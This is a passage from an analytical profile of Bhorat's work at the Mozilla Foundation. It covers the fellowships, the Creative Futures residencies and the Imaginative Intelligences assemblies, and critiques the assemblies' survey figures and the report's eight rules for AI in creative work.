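He does not always keep to this. When he discusses resistance, he describes Moschion, an Athenian slave who stole money from his master and was tortured twice, and he gives piracy as the digital equivalent. But someone who downloads a film illegally is not taking back the product of their own forced labour, and does not risk torture. His table of digital risks also leaves out the miners, although their situation is the most like slavery of any in the article.

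### Remedies and the ownership test

Because he thinks the losses reinforce each other, Bhorat wants to address ownership, skills, independence, deliberation and emotional balance together. On ownership, he considers public control of technology companies but notes the risk that sweeping state ownership will end in dictatorship. He also suggests co-operatives and "predistribution", meaning giving people shares and votes in technology companies before the state taxes anyone or pays out benefits. He says individuals can also resist by using open-source software, feeding platforms misleading data, hacking, or taking a break from their devices. He declines to say which of these are acceptable, which gives readers little help in choosing between them, even though hacking can be a crime.

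The low-code tools he had recommended when writing for Brookings do poorly by this standard. A merchant who builds a shop on Shopify gains some skill and some control over the result, which helps with the inequality of use. But the merchant doesn't own the platform and depends on the company's prices and rules. Bhorat describes this kind of dependence in the 2023 article, and the machinist has the same problem with the tape.

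Bhorat's test can't require people to own every layer of technology beneath their work, since almost nobody does, and he accepts that dependence on infrastructure is older than computers. A more workable test would be whether people can take what they have made and run it somewhere else. An open-source low-code tool would usually pass, and so would code written by an AI agent if the user can keep and run it without the agent.

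## Work at the Mozilla Foundation

In his fellowship papers, Bhorat argued that people should have more say over the technology they use. At the Mozilla Foundation, he runs programmes that pay people to build or prototype technology that gives users more say.

### From adviser to vice president

The Mozilla project began in 1998, when the browser company Netscape released its code to the public. Netscape gave $2 million to start the Mozilla Foundation in 2003, according to the Foundation's *This is who we are*. The Foundation gives grants, teaches, campaigns and does research, and it owns the Mozilla Corporation, which handles the commercial work. In 2019 the Foundation made "trustworthy AI" its main cause, meaning AI with protections such as privacy and fairness built in from the start.

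Bhorat was working at the Mozilla Foundation by 8 October 2025, when he appeared in a press release as Senior Advisor, AI Ecosystem Strategy. He probably joined after 2023, since he gave USC as his affiliation in the article on Aristotle that December.

By late February 2026 he was Vice President, Imagination and Strategic Growth. The promotion may have come within weeks of the October press release, because an overview on the Foundation's wiki marked as updated in 2025 lists him with the new title, though someone could have edited the staff list later. He still held the post on 23 September 2026, when The News International published *Mozilla calls out Zuckerberg, Musk in new NYC ad campaign* (2026), and nothing since then suggests that he has left.

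Bhorat is the Mozilla Foundation vice president in charge of imagination. The foundation's *Leadership Team* page describes the job largely in financial terms, with "capital vehicles" and technology futures that become "investable". Finding partners and money is evidently a large part of the job, and his M.B.A. and investment business would be useful preparation. The page also credits him with leading the Mozilla fellowships and Creative Futures.

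### The fellowships

The fellowship programme is more than ten years old and has supported over 200 people, so Bhorat inherited it. The Mozilla Foundation's *Supporting tech's next leaders* lists eleven fellows for 2025, eight of them in Africa or Latin America.

For 2026 the Foundation planned to appoint up to ten more fellows. According to its *2026 Mozilla Fellows Request for Nominations*, a fellow who joins a host organisation receives $100,000 and one who works independently receives $125,000, including $25,000 for the project in each case. Host organisations choose the problems their fellows work on. Instituto Fogo Cruzado, which collects data on armed violence in Brazil, wanted automated tools to expand its tracking of police violence from four state capitals to 27. Open Supply Hub, which maps global supply chains, wanted someone to find out what data grassroots trade unions need to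 hold companies to account.

Fellows own the copyright and patents in what they make, but they agree to release their code and non-confidential content under open licences. They can therefore run their work elsewhere, unlike the Shopify merchant in Bhorat's example, and so can other people.

One fellow, Rose Njeri Tunguru, is building a system to help Kenyans check election results for themselves. Tunguru appeared on one of the posters that the Foundation put up around New York in September 2026, during the United Nations General Assembly. Other posters mocked Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos. Bhorat told reporters that the campaign's aim was to "poke a hole in the mythology" that innovation happens in one particular way, a point he also makes in his historical argument about machine tools.

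### Creative Futures

Creative Futures pays artists and programmers to make experimental technology. Its main residency programme, Counterstructures, ran in New York from February to April 2026 with the digital arts organisation Rhizome. The eight residencies (one went to a duo) ended with a showing at the New Museum on 16 May.

The Mozilla Foundation (2026) described the results as both artworks and prototypes. They included sensing systems that make environmental damage easier to see, interfaces that expose the human labour behind AI, and ways for communities to take part in decisions about datasets. In the announcement, Bhorat said, "Everyone is optimizemaxxing. These eight people had the nerve to imagine instead." Prototypes can show that a different design is possible, but a ten-week residency was unlikely to show whether anyone would use these designs outside a museum.

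The Mozilla Foundation's *Creative Futures* also paid modestly, offering each resident a $2,000 stipend and $500 for materials. Residents had to live in New York for all ten weeks, but the group met only weekly, so the stipend was not meant as a full-time wage. Still, $200 a week mostly suits artists with another income, which is awkward for a programme concerned with how precarious creative work has become.

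In January 2026 the Mozilla Foundation and the Doris Duke Foundation, an American arts funder, began a larger project, Artists Make Technology. The Doris Duke Foundation's *Announcing a Multi-foundation $6.5M Commitment* (2026) called it an "eight-figure investment", but that referred to the $11 million target, of which the two foundations and the Ford and Hewlett foundations had committed $6.5 million. The plan sets aside $6 million for up to 40 grants and technical help for performing artists and technologists, $4 million for artists to work with Mozilla's engineers, and $1 million for meetings. If the plan succeeds, the collaboration with engineers is the most interesting part from Bhorat's point of view, because artists would help build the tools. In November 2026 Mozilla and Doris Duke announced a meeting of artists in Detroit (Mozilla Foundation, *Detroit to Host First Gathering of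 Artists Reimagining the Future of Technology*, 2026).

### The Imaginative Intelligences assemblies

Bhorat's best-known work with artists at the Foundation began in Los Angeles in early 2025 with a series of assemblies called Imaginative Intelligences. The Foundation and the Berggruen Institute, where Bhorat had been a fellow, brought together 91 creative workers, technologists and academics at the Bradbury Building and the Hearst Estate to discuss what creative purpose means now that AI can produce art.

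Gabriel Kahan, who calls himself a "creative practitioner", designed the assemblies using the Creative Assembly, a method he had developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Mozilla Foundation's *Imaginative Intelligences* describes a Creative Assembly as a six-hour session that uses stories, listening exercises and craft to help a mixed group express a problem they share. Earlier assemblies on other subjects had included gang members, police officers, pastors, homeowners and homeless people, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Imaginative Intelligences*.

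The 91 participants met in five sessions of 12 to 20 people each. They listened to one another blindfolded, built physical models by hand, and talked with the help of a facilitator. The organisers recorded nearly 30 hours of audio, about six hours per session, along with more than 60 hours of film and 4,500 photographs. They also transcribed every session. This material should be good evidence of how the participants reasoned.

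The participants also answered a survey. The Mozilla Foundation's *Hollywood Creatives Call for AI Redesign* (2025) summarized the results on 8 October 2025, when the two organisations published their report. Of the participants, 97% had adopted AI, but fewer than half felt confident in their technical knowledge of it. Among the creative workers, 63% felt unrepresented in debates about AI and in its development. Two-thirds of the creative workers and three-quarters of the technologists worried about AI's effect on economic opportunity.

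These percentages are hard to interpret because the announcement doesn't give the number of respondents or a breakdown of the 91 into creative workers and technologists. Job displacement was the most common worry, cited by nearly one in four, or about 22 people if all 91 answered. The announcement also reports that creative workers "overwhelmingly" named personalization as what AI tools lacked, but the figure is only 24%.

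A bigger problem is that the participants chose to attend. The organisers invited people to spend half a day discussing AI, and an illustrator who refuses to use it had less reason to accept than one who was already experimenting with it, so the 97% can't be an estimate of how many people in Hollywood use AI. The invitation also promised that participants' ideas would feed into Mozilla initiatives to protect creators' interests, which would appeal most to people who already thought those interests needed protecting.

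The organisers' question also influenced the result. They asked what kind of technology "creativity itself" would design, and concluded that creative workers want to redesign AI instead of rejecting it. Someone who has agreed to design a technology has more or less set aside the option of not having it. The conclusion may be true of most film workers, but an assembly built around redesign is a poor way to find out. A survey of a random sample of union members that let them choose to reject AI would be much better.

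The assemblies still have some value. They produced the idea that a tool should sometimes slow its user down, which a questionnaire about AI would probably have missed because few people would think to ask about it. They can also show what a group of informed people came to think after hours of discussion, and why. The organisers claimed more than this when they called the result "Hollywood's" rules.

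### Hollywood's 8 Rules for AI

The report, *Creativity is Collective*, proposes eight rules for people who build AI systems. In plain words, they are:

1. Help people explore ideas, and don't just give them a finished product.
2. Leave room for accidents and surprises.
3. Keep some difficulty in the work, because limits make people think.
4. Trace where the system's ideas come from, and credit the histories and cultures behind them.
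5. Start from what the artist is trying to do, and adapt to it.
6. Let artists see how the system makes decisions and step in to guide them.
7. Allow for slow, layered work instead of forcing instant results.
8. Consider the effects on labour, culture and society before building the system.

The sixth rule is the most directly concerned with who controls an AI tool. Suppose a film editor uses a program to cut a scene. Under this rule, the editor should be able to find out why the program dropped a shot and change how it makes the remaining cuts. Finding out why is difficult because a program can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached the result. Even without a reliable explanation, the editor would get some benefit from being able to change how the program works.

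Under the fifth rule, the tool should follow the creator's intent, which is fine for a painter working alone. But in a studio, the writer and the company may want different things from the same program, and the company usually buys it. A studio could choose a tool that adapts well to each writer's purpose and then employ half as many writers. Only the eighth rule is relevant here. Under it, builders should be aware of the effects on labour, but it includes no guidance on what to do about them.

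The fourth rule, on control over the work that goes into AI, calls for credit but does not mention permission or payment, which a songwriter might reasonably care about more. The Foundation's own call for 2026 fellows goes further and seeks systems for "consent, attribution, and compensation". The report aimed to get policymakers to look beyond copyright, towards human purpose and shared benefit. That is a sensible ambition, but copyright is one of the few ways artists can already refuse or charge for a use of their work, so the rules would have to add to copyright, not replace it.

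None of the eight rules is about owning the tools. An artist could lose access to a transparent, patient and adaptable program if the company raised the price. Ownership came first among the losses in Bhorat's 2023 article, so its absence here is some evidence that he did not simply write his own views into the report. The third rule is closer to his earlier work, in which he argued that people lose skills and judgment they stop using. But it is hard to reconcile with the fifth and sixth unless artists can turn the difficulty off, because otherwise a designer decides how hard their work should be.

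### Bhorat's part in the project

Kahan designed the assemblies, and the participants supplied the ideas. Bhorat's contribution is harder to establish. The October announcement calls Kahan "Project Co-Lead", which implies at least one other leader. Bhorat is an obvious candidate because he spoke for Mozilla and had links with both organisations, but the announcement gives only his job title.

Bhorat called the rules a blueprint for systems that "honor creative process and purpose", and said people could still choose whether AI flattens culture or helps it flourish. He also said creative workers had told the organisers "clearly" that art must rest on process, purpose and human lineage. This is his summary of their views, although he obviously agrees with it.

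In the announcement, Kahan said that machines can't embody the pain, joy and mortality that give human creativity its meaning. In his preface in the Berggruen Institute's *Creativity is Collective*, he is much warmer towards machines and imagines "systems we love, and that love us back". The preface is not evidence of Bhorat's own view. Bhorat had spent his fellowship years worrying about people's dependence on digital systems, and an AI system that "nurtures" its users, as Kahan also hopes, could make that dependence worse.

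### What happened to the rules

Mozilla has done most of the work of promoting the rules. An edition of Counterstructures with a partner called tiat turned them into objects and tools, and the Foundation commissioned a magazine for creative workers with a print run of 500. It also opened a public petition, *Sign*, which renames the rules "8 Rules for AI from Creative Communities". The new title no longer attributes the rules to the film industry, but "creative communities" includes even more people who took no part in drafting them.

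No studio, union or legislature is known to have adopted the rules. They are voluntary for now, though the Foundation runs programmes where entertainment workers, legal scholars and union representatives discuss creative rights and AI, and these might lead to binding rules. The current rules also give artists little of the leverage recommended in Bhorat's Carr Center paper, since a petition carries no threat comparable to the boycott that protected South African cashiers.

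Others in Hollywood have also written rules for AI. The Ankler's *First Look* reports that the producer Kathleen Kennedy privately gathered filmmakers, actors, studio executives and technologists for more than three years before the group published a framework for human-controlled AI. Kennedy's group was also invited, but it included studio executives, who can decide what their companies buy. Mozilla lists producers but no studio executives among the professions at its assemblies.
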